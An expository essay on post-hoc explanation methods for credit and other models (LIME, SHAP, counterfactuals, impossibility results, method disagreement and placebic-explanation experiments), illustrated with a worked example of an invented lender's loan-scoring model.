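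The method also takes little computation. With 5,000 altered copies, explaining one prediction took under three seconds on a laptop for a collection of 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes for an image-recognition network. LIME is meant for models with hundreds of inputs. It would be pointless for the invented lender, because a refused applicant has only three altered copies (no default, no gap, or neither) and the lender could print all three scores. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear formula may not fit the model's behaviour even close to the case being explained, and they suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and reporting it with the explanation.

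### Sharing out a score

Suppose someone asks how much of a refused applicant's low score is due to her default and how much to her gap. Compared with a clean record, a default alone lowers the score by 0.15 and a gap alone lowers it by 0.10, but both together lower it by 0.55. The extra 0.30 arises only when both are present. A *feature attribution* method, which gives each input a number for its part in the result, needs a rule for dividing such amounts between the inputs.

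The most popular rule comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how players should divide what they earn together when the amount each adds depends on who has already joined. He proposed imagining that the players join one at a time, and giving each player the average of what they add across every possible order of joining. Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied this rule to models in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and called the method SHAP. In SHAP, the players are the facts about a person, and the amount to divide is the gap between her score and the average score.

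Let v(S) be the score one would expect after learning only the facts in the set S, with the unknown facts averaged out. With n facts in all, the contribution of fact i is

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of facts in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the facts in S come before i.

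For the refused applicant there are four values to work out:

- v(nothing) = 0.80, the average score
- v(default) = 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.68
- v(gap) = 0.50 × 0.85 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.625
- v(both) = 0.40, her actual score

Two facts can arrive in two orders:

| Order | Contribution of the default | Contribution of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Default first | 0.68 − 0.80 = −0.12 | 0.40 − 0.68 = −0.28 |
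| Gap first | 0.40 − 0.625 = −0.225 | 0.625 − 0.80 = −0.175 |
| Average | −0.1725 | −0.2275 |

The contributions add up to her score, since 0.80 − 0.1725 − 0.2275 = 0.40. The gap makes the larger contribution, even though a default lowers a score more on its own. Half of all applicants have a default, so the average of 0.80 already includes much of its effect. Gaps are rarer, so hers moves her score further from the average.

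Lundberg and Lee argue for this rule from three requirements. The contributions must add up to the score, a missing fact must have a contribution of zero, and if the model changes so that a fact adds at least as much as before in every combination, its contribution must not fall. Only Shapley's rule satisfies all three. The proof does not specify how to average out the unknown facts. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average score among cases that share the known facts, then often simplify by treating the inputs as independent. The inputs in the loan example are independent, so both methods give the same result.

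The exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of facts grows, because two facts have four combinations and 30 have more than a billion. Users approximate instead, for example by sampling orders at random. Lundberg and Lee also found that a LIME-style regression would recover the Shapley values if its weights followed a particular formula, and they turned this into a general-purpose method called Kernel SHAP. Other versions of SHAP run faster by using the structure of a particular type of model.

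### From contributions to a list of reasons

An applicant who receives "−0.2275" in a letter will not know what to do with it. But attributions can help an American lender choose the reasons it has to state for a refusal. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, all of them at the bank Wells Fargo, describe how. The lender picks an approved applicant, real or hypothetical, to compare with the refused one. It then divides the difference between their scores among the inputs, and the inputs with the largest harmful shares become the reasons. (Banks usually make the division in log-odds, a rescaled form of the probability, but the method also works with probabilities.)

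In a model without interactions, each input's share is its weight times the difference between the two applicants on that input. When inputs interact, Nair and colleagues average over the possible orders of the inputs, which they show is equivalent to Shapley's rule with a single comparison applicant in place of the population average. They rejected LIME because a refused applicant and an approved one may be far apart, and a formula that fits cases near one may not fit the other.

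The lender then has to choose the comparison applicant, and the choice can change the order of the reasons. Nair and colleagues say that banks commonly use a record with values at or near the best possible. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, report that the official commentary on the American rules describes comparisons with applicants at or just above the pass mark, and also with all applicants. The invented lender gets a different list each time:

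| Comparison | Share of the default | Share of the gap | Reasons, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all applicants (0.80) | −0.1725 | −0.2275 | employment gap, past default |
| Clean record (0.95) | −0.30 | −0.25 | past default, employment gap |
| Lowest passing record, default only (0.80) | 0 | −0.40 | employment gap |

When the comparison applicant has a clean record, a default lowers the score by 0.15 if it is added first and by 0.45 if it is added after the gap, an average of 0.30. The gap lowers the score by 0.10 or 0.40, an average of 0.25. In the last row, the comparison applicant also has a default, so the default explains none of the difference and is left off the list. The arithmetic is correct in every row.

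Sudjianto and Burakov found the same effect in a simulation with more realistic credit records. One refused applicant had a recent serious delinquency (a badly overdue payment) and was using 53% of her available revolving credit, such as credit cards. The delinquency was the main reason for her refusal when she was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed. With her record and the model unchanged, the main reason became her use of credit when she was compared with people who had narrowly passed with payment histories more like hers, and who used 27% of their credit on average.

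The lender must also decide what counts as one reason. Sudjianto and Burakov treat a card's balance, its limit and the percentage used as a single item, because any two of these determine the third. Finally, the lender matches the item to a standard phrase, such as "length of employment", which *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) quotes from the official sample form. These phrases leave out the numbers and the comparison, so an applicant who reads "employment gap, past default" cannot tell how much each factor mattered or whom they were compared with. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that the reasons must relate to factors the lender actually scored, but that the rules allow different ways of selecting them.

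### The smallest change that alters the result

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change, without dividing up the score. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of someone who learns that she was refused a loan because her income was £30,000, and that she would have got it with £45,000. She does not need to know how the model works. They intended such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it, and find out what to change before applying again.

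To compute one, the operator keeps the model fixed and searches for an altered case x′ that gets the desired score while staying as close as possible to the real case x. In symbols, it minimises

λ × [model(x′) − desired score]² + distance(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the desired score and the second penalises changing the case. The operator solves the problem repeatedly, increasing λ each time, until the score is close enough. Starting the search from different random points can produce different counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people more than one, because the closest may involve something they cannot change.

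What counts as close is again a choice. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes to all the inputs, after dividing each change by how much that input typically varies:

distance(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The median absolute deviation (MAD) of an input is the median distance of people's values from the median value. Using it lets inputs that vary widely change by more, and favours answers that alter only a few inputs.

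"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" shows how much the choice of distance measure matters, using a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. For one student with a predicted grade slightly above average, the search looked for the smallest change to her inputs that would have made the prediction exactly average. When the inputs were not scaled, the search cut her earlier grade average from 3.1 to 1.5 and barely changed her exam score. When each input was scaled by its standard deviation, her grade average fell only to 3.0, while her exam score dropped from 39 to 34.

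The first searches also gave people impossible values for race, such as 0.3 on a scale where 0 meant white and 1 meant Black. When the researchers allowed only 0 or 1, every counterfactual for a Black student changed the student's race to white. This is evidence that race affected the result, which could be grounds for a challenge. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged would not prove that race had no effect, because it is only one of the ways to get a different result.

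For the invented lender, the search takes two lines:

- without the default: 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, approve
- without the gap: 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80, approve

The suggested distance can't rank these two answers. Since 70% of applicants have no gap, the median gap and the median deviation are both 0, and the formula would divide by zero. Wachter and colleagues offer their formula only as a first choice to refine for each task. If the lender instead counts each changed fact as one step, the two answers tie, and the lender should give the applicant both.

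These answers also show how easily someone could misread a SHAP value. The default's contribution was −0.1725, but removing the default would raise her score by 0.45. Removing the gap would raise it by only 0.40, although SHAP ranks the gap as the larger influence. SHAP compares her with the average applicant and splits the effect of the interaction between the two facts. A counterfactual changes only one fact, but that removes the whole interaction.

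The search is fast for neural networks because their scores change smoothly, so the operator can calculate which small change would help most. The scores of models made of decision trees change in jumps, so the operator has to search in other ways, such as trying changes one by one.

### Which methods are in use

The best figures for finance come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms run with the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the firms using AI, 81% used some explanation method, and over half used three or more. Feature importance, a general ranking of a model's inputs, was the most common method at 72%, followed by Shapley values at 64%. Gradient boosting was the most common type of model, with 32% of all uses. The Bank planned another edition for 2026, according to an April 2026 letter reposted by RegAlert.

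Outside finance the evidence is thinner. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 experts who build systems that process text. Eight had used SHAP-based methods, seven had used LIME, and six had used gradient-based methods, which measure how sensitive a network's output is to each part of the input and therefore require access to the network's internals. *XAI-Arena* (2026) still lists SHAP and LIME among the common methods in practice, along with DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals. It also names two methods that describe a model as a whole. Permutation importance measures how much each input adds to the model's accuracy, and partial dependence plots chart how predictions change as one input changes.

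These sources describe what developers and firms use, and the Bank's survey covers applications from fraud detection to customer service. A bank that computes Shapley values may use them only to test its own model, so the survey's 64% figure does not measure how many customers have received an explanation based on them.

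## How much of the model does a simple explanation miss?

The surrogate fitted to the invented lender's model captures about 85% of the variation in the model's scores, but its decision differs from the model's for 15% of applicants. The two figures add up to 100% only by coincidence. The 15% are people with an employment gap and no past default, whom the model approves with a score of 0.85 and the surrogate refuses with 0.745.

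Because of this small error, the surrogate refuses everyone with a gap and approves everyone else, regardless of past defaults. The model refuses only people with both a gap and a past default. An auditor who relied on the surrogate would expect the lender to refuse 30% of applicants, twice the true figure. She would also overestimate how many women the lender refuses, because gaps are more common among women.

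The Shapley values rank the gap above the default, although removing the default would raise a refused applicant's score more. This ranking and the surrogate's errors both result from the interaction between the default and the gap. A surrogate without an interaction term can only add up separate effects, so its scores for "neither" and "both" must have the same total as its scores for "default only" and "gap only". In the lender's model, those totals are 1.35 and 1.65, so any such surrogate will get at least one of the four scores wrong by 0.075 or more.

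SHAP does include the interaction, but it has to divide it between the two facts:

| Part of the formula | Contribution of the default | Contribution of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Separate effects | −0.075 | −0.07 |
| Interaction | −0.0975 | −0.1575 |
| Total | −0.1725 | −0.2275 |

The gap ranks above the default only because it is assigned a larger share of the interaction. Without the interaction, the surrogate would match the model exactly and the default would rank first on both measures.

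### Must an explanation be wrong?

The computer scientist Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that errors like these are unavoidable. An explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it, so any explanation of a model that is still a black box must be wrong somewhere. She adds that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and people who cannot tell when it is wrong cannot trust it or the model.

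The first step of Rudin's argument works for surrogates, and Rudin defines an explanation as a separate model that is supposed to copy most of the black box's behaviour. But an explanation can be incomplete without being false. "Without the gap, you would have got the loan" is entirely true of the refused applicant, even though it leaves out the default. Rudin's argument does not apply to partial explanations that make narrow claims like this one.

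Her argument about the 90% is stronger, but it depends on where the errors are. The lender's surrogate is always right when it predicts an approval and right half the time when it predicts a refusal. A reader who knew both figures, rather than only that the surrogate agrees with the model for 85% of applicants, could rely on it for approvals and ignore it for refusals.

Rudin also points out that a surrogate can imitate a model closely while using different inputs. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Both are correlated with race in the data she has worked with, so a surrogate that used race could make fairly accurate predictions, and its explanation would be that someone is predicted to be arrested because he is Black. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this kind of mistake with COMPAS, a tool that American courts use. ProPublica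 fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. According to Rudin, COMPAS does not seem to be linear, and it may not depend on race except through age and criminal history.

Fidelity figures would not reveal such a mistake, because they compare only outputs. If the lender's refusals fall mostly on women, a regulator may want to act whatever the cause, but telling the lender to delete an input for sex would not fix the problem, because the model has no such input.

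### Can an inaccurate account still help?

Scientists often use inaccurate models. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, the philosopher Fleisher (2022) thinks post-hoc explanations can work the same way. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules took up almost no space and never attracted each other. No real gas is like this, and philosophers call such a deliberate inaccuracy an *idealisation*. The van der Waals equation is more accurate, but someone who learns the simpler law still understands something new about gases.

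Fleisher is replying to Boris Babic and others, who say that post-hoc explanations offer only "ersatz understanding" because they work differently from the model and sometimes give different results. Fleisher accepts this, but points out that the gas law differs from real gases in the same two ways.

Fleisher lists three signs that an inaccuracy is an idealisation rather than a mistake. It makes the account simple enough to follow. It shows what is unimportant by setting its effect to zero, as the ideal gas law does with the forces between molecules. It can also leave out things that do matter so that one pattern stands out. For example, biologists' model of why vampire bats share food assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Fleisher finds all three signs in LIME, which fits a short formula, gives unimportant facts no weight, and looks only at small changes to a case. He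 does not consider the signs conclusive, since a model should also predict well.

The lender's surrogate is simple, but it does poorly on the rest. The interaction it leaves out is the largest term in the formula, so treating it as zero hides something important. The statement "a gap subtracts 0.10 if you have never defaulted" is even simpler and is exactly right within its limits. Fleisher notes that people who use the gas law know well where it stops working. A reader of the surrogate would also need to know where it stops working, and the formula does not show this.

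Some simplifications are also unacceptable because they misplace blame. *SIDEs* (2024) describes a model of nitrogen pollution that RIVM, the Dutch health institute, built in 2021. To reduce the computation, the model let nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, but nitrogen from farms much further. This simplification later had to be removed because it put too much of the blame on farms. *SIDEs* agrees with Fleisher that science has not required strict fidelity to the truth, but raises the question of what separates a good distortion from a deceptive one. Like the Dutch model, the lender's surrogate misplaces blame, shifting it from defaults to gaps.

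Fleisher himself sets a stricter standard for the justification a lender owes an applicant. If the lender tells her that her income was too low, her income must actually have led to the decision. His defence of idealisation is therefore more useful to a developer studying a model than to a lender writing a refusal letter. He also concedes that explanation methods often disagree with each other, and that successful uses may still be rare.

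### How much do the methods disagree?

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method to explain a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They worried most when methods disagreed about which inputs mattered most, how those inputs ranked, or whether each one counted for or against the result. Nearly all thought it made no sense to compare the numbers that different methods gave each input. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) explains that these numbers are not comparable because SHAP values are in units of probability, while LIME's weights depend on how much each input varies in the training data.

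Krishna and colleagues then applied six methods to models of four datasets. Two of the methods were LIME and Kernel SHAP, and the other four used the internal slopes of the model. The extent of the disagreement depended heavily on the data:

| Data | What the methods explained | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Court records (COMPAS), 7 inputs | A neural network's predictions of risk | For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rankings ran in roughly opposite orders for some defendants |
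| German credit records, 20 inputs | Predictions of credit risk | Generally weaker than for the court records |
| News articles | A network's choice of topic | Most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words |
| Photographs, divided into patches | A network's choice of label | LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement |
| Photographs, pixel by pixel | The same | Two of the slope-based methods had a rank correlation of 0.001 |

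The researchers asked people who work with these methods how they deal with conflicts. In 86% of the answers, people either described an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know.

The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that their disagreement is informative only if they are meant to compute the same quantity, and that often they are not. For example, SHAP and the counterfactuals rank the refused applicant's two facts differently, and both rankings are correct. But an applicant who receives only a list of reasons cannot tell which quantity the lender computed.

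There is also no neutral test of which explanation is most faithful. One common test deletes the inputs that an explanation calls important and measures how much the score changes. Another keeps only those inputs and checks whether the score stays the same. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves that these two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. The result also depends on how an input is deleted. Suppose an auditor wants to know which of the refused applicant's two facts matters more. If she deletes a fact by averaging over the people who have it and those who do not, the score changes by 0.28 for the gap and 0.225 for the default, so the gap appears to matter more. If she changes "yes" to "no" instead, the score changes by 0.40 for the gap and 0.45 for the default, so the default appears to matter more. The paper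 concludes that an auditor has to justify such choices by the purpose of the explanation, because faithfulness alone does not determine them.

More recent measurements show that even a single method can give different explanations for the same decision. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that confidently refuses credit to an applicant called Alice. In one run of SHAP, the top three reasons are the amount she wanted to borrow, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In a second run, on the same model and the same data about her, they are her savings, checking account and credit history.

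This happens because the program estimates the values from a random sample. Hwang and colleagues used samples of 100 people, as the official SHAP tutorials commonly do, and ran each explanation five times. They tested five types of model on four datasets about income, credit and diabetes. The explanations were unstable throughout, even for high-confidence predictions. Drawing a new sample generally changed the explanation more than retraining the model did on the larger datasets, while retraining had the larger effect on the smaller ones. The top reason could change even when the numbers looked stable, which matters because people mostly read the ranking.

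Their results do not apply to every use of SHAP. They tested versions that work on any model, and versions designed for one type of model may be more stable. More computation also helps. In an earlier study they cite, explanations became more stable as the sample grew from 100 people to 1,000. But a single run with 9,000 applicants already took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. The invented lender does not have this problem because it can calculate its values exactly from four groups.

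Explanations also depend on which of several equally good models the operator chose. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, trained two types of model on the same diabetes data. The models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ considerably even when they made the same prediction for a person. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares models that make the same predictions, using SHAP throughout, and attributes the remaining disagreement between explanations to the type of model. Two models can reach the same result in different ways, so these differences are not errors in the explanations. They are still awkward for an applicant, because the reason she is given may depend on a technical choice that did not affect her result.

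### What the impossibility theorem rules out

A SHAP value can be correct without showing an applicant what would happen if she changed something. Suppose a lender scores people on income alone. An applicant's SHAP value is then her score minus the average score. If she scores 0.60 and the average is 0.70, her value is −0.10. As long as those two scores stayed the same, her value would be −0.10 whether the score rose or fell with income near her own, so she cannot tell from it whether earning slightly more would help.

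Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of this result. It covers every attribution method with two properties:

- *Completeness:* the contributions add up to the difference between the person's score and the average score.
- *Linearity:* if the model just adds up a separate effect for each input, each contribution depends only on that input's own effect.

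SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method often used with neural networks.

Suppose someone uses an attribution to decide whether a model's score rises or falls as one input increases slightly. She may use any rule she likes, such as "if the contribution is negative, the score falls". Let the rule's sensitivity be its chance of recognising a rise and its specificity its chance of recognising a fall, each measured on the model for which the rule does worst. The theorem states that

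sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule that uses only the attribution can guarantee a better result than guessing. The same limit applies to any other question about how the score responds to small changes, including whether it responds at all.

The proof shows that for any pattern of behaviour near a person, and any attribution, some model has both. A model whose score rises near her and one whose score falls can therefore share an attribution, and no rule can use it to tell them apart. This is possible because completeness ties the attribution to the average score, which depends on people far from her. Changing how a model treats those people can change her attribution without changing the model's behaviour near her.

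The theorem requires that the input can vary around the person's value and that the comparison data include values outside the small range she is asking about. The model must also come from a family flexible enough to behave one way near her and quite differently elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition, but the invented lender's formula does not. The formula's yes-or-no inputs also put it outside the theorem.

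The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees, so it doesn't show that SHAP values are random or always misleading, and someone who knows more about the model may do better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at average performance. For one simple family of curves, they proved that the sign of the attribution is wrong at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could show which way to change an input, or whether the input mattered. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME and two slope-based methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

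A contribution of zero is especially easy to misread. In the loan example, the default contributes zero if the lender compares the refused applicant with someone who has only a default, yet removing the default would get her the loan. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials whose researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry requirements had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that this inference is not safe in general.

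Several things remain possible. Attribution methods generally describe linear models correctly, and the slope of a score is reliable for very small changes. The most dependable approach is to run the model many times and see what it does. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model responds to any of ten inputs, with no false alarms and over 90% of real effects detected. (This assumes that the score cannot jump too suddenly.)

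*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, establishes a separate limit on ranking inputs by importance. When two inputs carry much the same information, equally good models may rely more on either one, so no single ranking of the two can be faithful to all of those models. A lender could avoid this problem by naming both inputs and stating that it cannot rank them.

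### Who chooses among the explanations?

Several correct explanations of the same decision would be an advantage if the person choosing among them wanted to help the applicant. Bordt and colleagues call such a situation cooperative, and give the example of a company that builds a diagnostic tool with the doctors who will use it. A loan refusal is adversarial, because the lender writes the explanation and the applicant may use it to challenge the lender.

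The lender chooses the model, the explanation method, the settings of that method, and often the people it compares the applicant with. If the invented lender would rather not draw attention to employment gaps, which might lead to questions about sex discrimination, it can compare the applicant with someone who has a clean record, which puts "past default" first among the reasons. Grouping the data differently can also change the main reason, because, as Sudjianto and Burakov note, the Shapley value of a group of related fields is not generally the sum of the values of the separate fields.

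Counterfactuals leave just as much choice. Bordt and colleagues used a common type of black-box model on the German credit records and found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. A lender cannot put them all in a letter, so it has to choose some. The counterfactuals also depend on the model. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of those generated from one model also worked for a second model that had made the same decision about that person.

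In their view, a complicated model has no single true reason for its decision that could settle which explanation is right. An outsider can reject an explanation method that ignores the model, but cannot show that one reasonable method is more correct than another. The lender can therefore, without lying, pick whichever explanation is hardest to challenge. People can also design explanations to mislead, but the lender does not need to.

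Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations of individual decisions are pointless or even harmful in adversarial situations. This is too strong for counterfactuals, because an applicant can still learn from a true one which of her records to check. But they are right that someone can do harm by choosing which true statements to give. In the earlier example with ten fields of data, an applicant lost money on average when the lender always named the field less likely to contain an error.

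Bordt and colleagues recommend that outside examiners test the model themselves. To check whether an explanation fits the model, an examiner must be able to enter cases and see the results. An examiner who can do that can also look for discrimination directly, with cases she chooses, so she has little need for the lender's explanation. With the invented lender, she could learn the whole rule from four test cases.

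This does not help an applicant who has no access to the model. A regulator could reduce the lender's freedom by setting the method and the comparison group in advance for all lenders, so that none could change them to suit a particular case. The lender would still choose its model, and that choice would determine some of the reasons the method produced.

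## What do people do with an explanation that tells them little?

If any polite paragraph would satisfy applicants, a lender would not need to choose its reasons carefully, or even give any. To test whether people respond to an explanation's content, researchers use *placebic explanations*, which look like explanations but carry no information about the decision. For example, the invented lender could write "We refused your application because it did not meet our criteria", which a refused applicant already knows. "Past default and employment gap" is also short, but gives her two facts to check.

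These experiments measure several outcomes that are easy to confuse. Trust is how strongly people believe the decision-maker is reliable or means well. Confidence is how sure they are of their own judgement, and accuracy is how often it is right. Willingness to appeal is how likely they are to challenge the decision. An explanation could raise an applicant's trust in the lender without making her better at spotting a mistake in her file. She would then be less likely to appeal against a wrong refusal.

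### Pushing in at the copying machine

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports the best-known experiment on empty reasons. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a copying machine at a New York university and asked to go first. Some heard only the request. Others also heard an empty reason, "because I have to make copies", or a real one, "because I'm in a rush". The request counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the person at the machine, and large if the experimenter had more.

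| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small request | 60% of 15 people | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large request | 24% of 25 people | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the request was small, but made no difference when it was large. Langer and her colleagues argued that people often follow a script of agreeing to a favour when they are given a reason, and that they start listening to the reason only when agreeing would take some effort.

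People often remember only the top row of the table, and even that result is uncertain. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, criticises a business book for using the experiment to claim that a meaningless reason persuades as well as a valid one. Across all 120 people, 37.5% agreed when given no reason, 50% when given the empty reason and 62.5% when given the real one. Gelman puts the difference between no reason and the empty reason at 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 11, so it could easily be chance. The difference for small requests is larger, at 33 points with a standard error of 14, but it comes from 30 people and is one of many comparisons the researchers could have made.

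Later experiments did not settle the matter. In a partial replication from 1985, Folkes also sent experimenters to copying machines but changed some of the wording. People agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently paying attention to the reason. Langer and her colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. This is a much weaker claim than the popular one, and Gelman thinks the original data are too noisy to support even that.

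It is also unclear which row of the table a loan refusal belongs in. A refused applicant might read the reason closely, because a loan matters more than a place in a queue. But agreeing to the large request at the copying machine took effort, whereas an applicant can accept a refusal by doing nothing and needs to make an effort only to dispute it.

### Do empty explanations make people trust a machine?

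In 2019, Eiband and colleagues were among the first to test placebic, or empty, explanations with an algorithm. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes the experiment, which used a prototype app that gave nutrition recommendations. People said they trusted the app more when it explained its recommendations, and empty explanations raised their trust about as much as real ones. The experiment was small, and it measured what people said about the app, not whether they could tell good recommendations from bad ones.

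*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) summarises several other experiments, which had mixed results. Pias and colleagues found that people agreed with an AI system's classifications much more often when it gave an empty explanation than when it gave none. But Liu found in 2021 that empty explanations increased trust only when people thought they came from a human. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found in 2022 that an empty explanation for removing an online comment made human moderators seem less biased, but not AI moderators.

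If this pattern is general, it matters who appears to give the explanation. A loan refusal letter signed by a named member of staff might reassure an applicant more than the same words on a screen, even if a model made the decision in both cases. Neither Liu nor Lee tested loan letters, so their results do not show this directly.

Explanations can also reduce trust. In an experiment by Nourani and colleagues, cited by both of these papers, an image-recognition system showed people which parts of a picture it had relied on. People thought the system was less accurate when the highlighted parts made no sense to them. That reaction is sensible if the highlighting shows what the system really used. But an operator who honestly discloses a strange reason may lose trust that a vaguer operator would keep.

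Lakkaraju and Bastani found in 2019 that domain experts' trust in a model depended on whether its explanation mentioned race and gender. The experts were paying attention to content that matters, but an operator could exploit this by showing them a surrogate that leaves out race and gender even if the model uses them. A selective explanation can therefore work on people who read closely, unlike placebic explanations, which work, when they do, on people who don't.

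### More confidence without more accuracy

A language model can now easily turn a table of SHAP values into a few readable sentences. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such sentences help a reader judge a prediction. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the explanations and also took the place of human readers.

The predictions were weekly forecasts of electricity use in a household near Paris. For each of 60 forecasts, the judges estimated whether the error was under 5%, 5 to 15%, 15 to 30%, or 30% and over, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They always saw the forecasting model's inputs, the SHAP values and the model's usual error. They were also given either the explanation written for that forecast, a placebo (an explanation written for a different forecast), or no explanation.

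| Explanation shown | Judgements | Correct | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| The real one | 240 | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| One written for another forecast | 240 | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Confidence was higher with both kinds of text, and Lukassen and colleagues conclude that seeing a text raised confidence, whatever it said. Their evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The rise was statistically clear for the real explanations (p = 0.002) but borderline for the placebo (p = 0.051). When they compared the real explanation with none again in another experiment, using the same task, confidence rose from 3.81 to 3.92, which was not a significant difference.

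The task may also have been too hard to reveal any benefit. The error was between 5 and 15% for 29 of the 60 forecasts, so a judge that always gave this answer would have been right 48.3% of the time, slightly more often than the judges were with any of the explanations. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out that the real explanations cut the odds of a correct answer by a third, or that they more than doubled them.

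A clearer result came from forecasts based on false data. Lukassen and colleagues altered the record of past electricity use so that winter weeks looked low and summer weeks looked high, then ran the forecasting model on it. They asked the judges whether each forecast was reliable. The judges caught 30% of the bad forecasts without an explanation, but only 15% with one. With explanations, they also accepted slightly more of the good forecasts, 98.3% compared with 95.0%. So the explanations did not help the judges tell good forecasts from bad ones, and mostly made them more willing to accept both.

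The explanations accurately described what the forecasting model had done with the false figures, but they presented those figures as normal. A loan letter could have the same fault. If the lender's file wrongly contains another person's default, "past default" accurately describes the model's reasoning and sounds like a good reason. But the applicant has an advantage over the language models, because she knows whether she has ever defaulted.

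It is unclear how far any of this applies to people. Lukassen and colleagues suspect the effect would be larger in humans, who are more easily swayed by fluent writing, but have not tested this. There is some evidence that explanations can give people false confidence. In an experiment by Chromik and colleagues, cited in *Beyond Satisfaction* by Shymanski and colleagues, people who had seen explanations of a few individual decisions overestimated how well they understood the system. They lowered their ratings of their understanding after answering questions about it.

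Lukassen and colleagues recommend designs that make readers do some of the thinking. They also recommend placing warnings about unusual data apart from the explanation, preferably before it. A lender could ask an applicant to check each listed fact against her own records before she reads how those facts led to the refusal.

### Explanations that teach something

Shymanski and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether people learn more from informative explanations than from empty ones. They call the informative kind *actionable*, meaning that it gives the reader new, relevant information she can use to decide what to do. They wrote all the explanations themselves.

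In the first experiment, about 100 people recruited online practised chess puzzles that involved two common tactics, the fork (attacking two pieces at once) and the pin (trapping a piece that shields a more valuable one). If they got a move wrong, a computer assistant recommended the right one. One group got no explanation, another got placebic explanations such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got actionable ones such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then solved test puzzles without help, and Shymanski and colleagues scored them on how quickly they solved the puzzles and how few moves they used.

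The second experiment used a less familiar subject, the age at which Americans should start claiming Social Security, the state pension. Shymanski and colleagues divided 189 people into three equal groups. After 10 practice cases, participants had to choose the best ages for 10 new cases, with a bonus for getting close. A placebic explanation might be that claiming at 70 produced the most benefits for this person. The actionable version was that the person had a long lifespan and should therefore claim later to get larger monthly payments.

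| Explanation in practice | Chess: average test score (higher is better) | Social Security: average test error in years (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.110 | 2.87 |
| Placebic | 0.102 | 3.05 |
| Actionable | 0.129 | 2.52 |

In both experiments, people who had seen actionable explanations did significantly better on the test than people who had seen placebic ones. Their advantage over people who had seen no explanation was not significant in chess. In the Social Security experiment, it was significant for the bonuses people earned but not for their average error. Placebic explanations were no better than no explanation. In the Social Security experiment, Shymanski and colleagues showed that the errors of these two groups were equal to within half a year.

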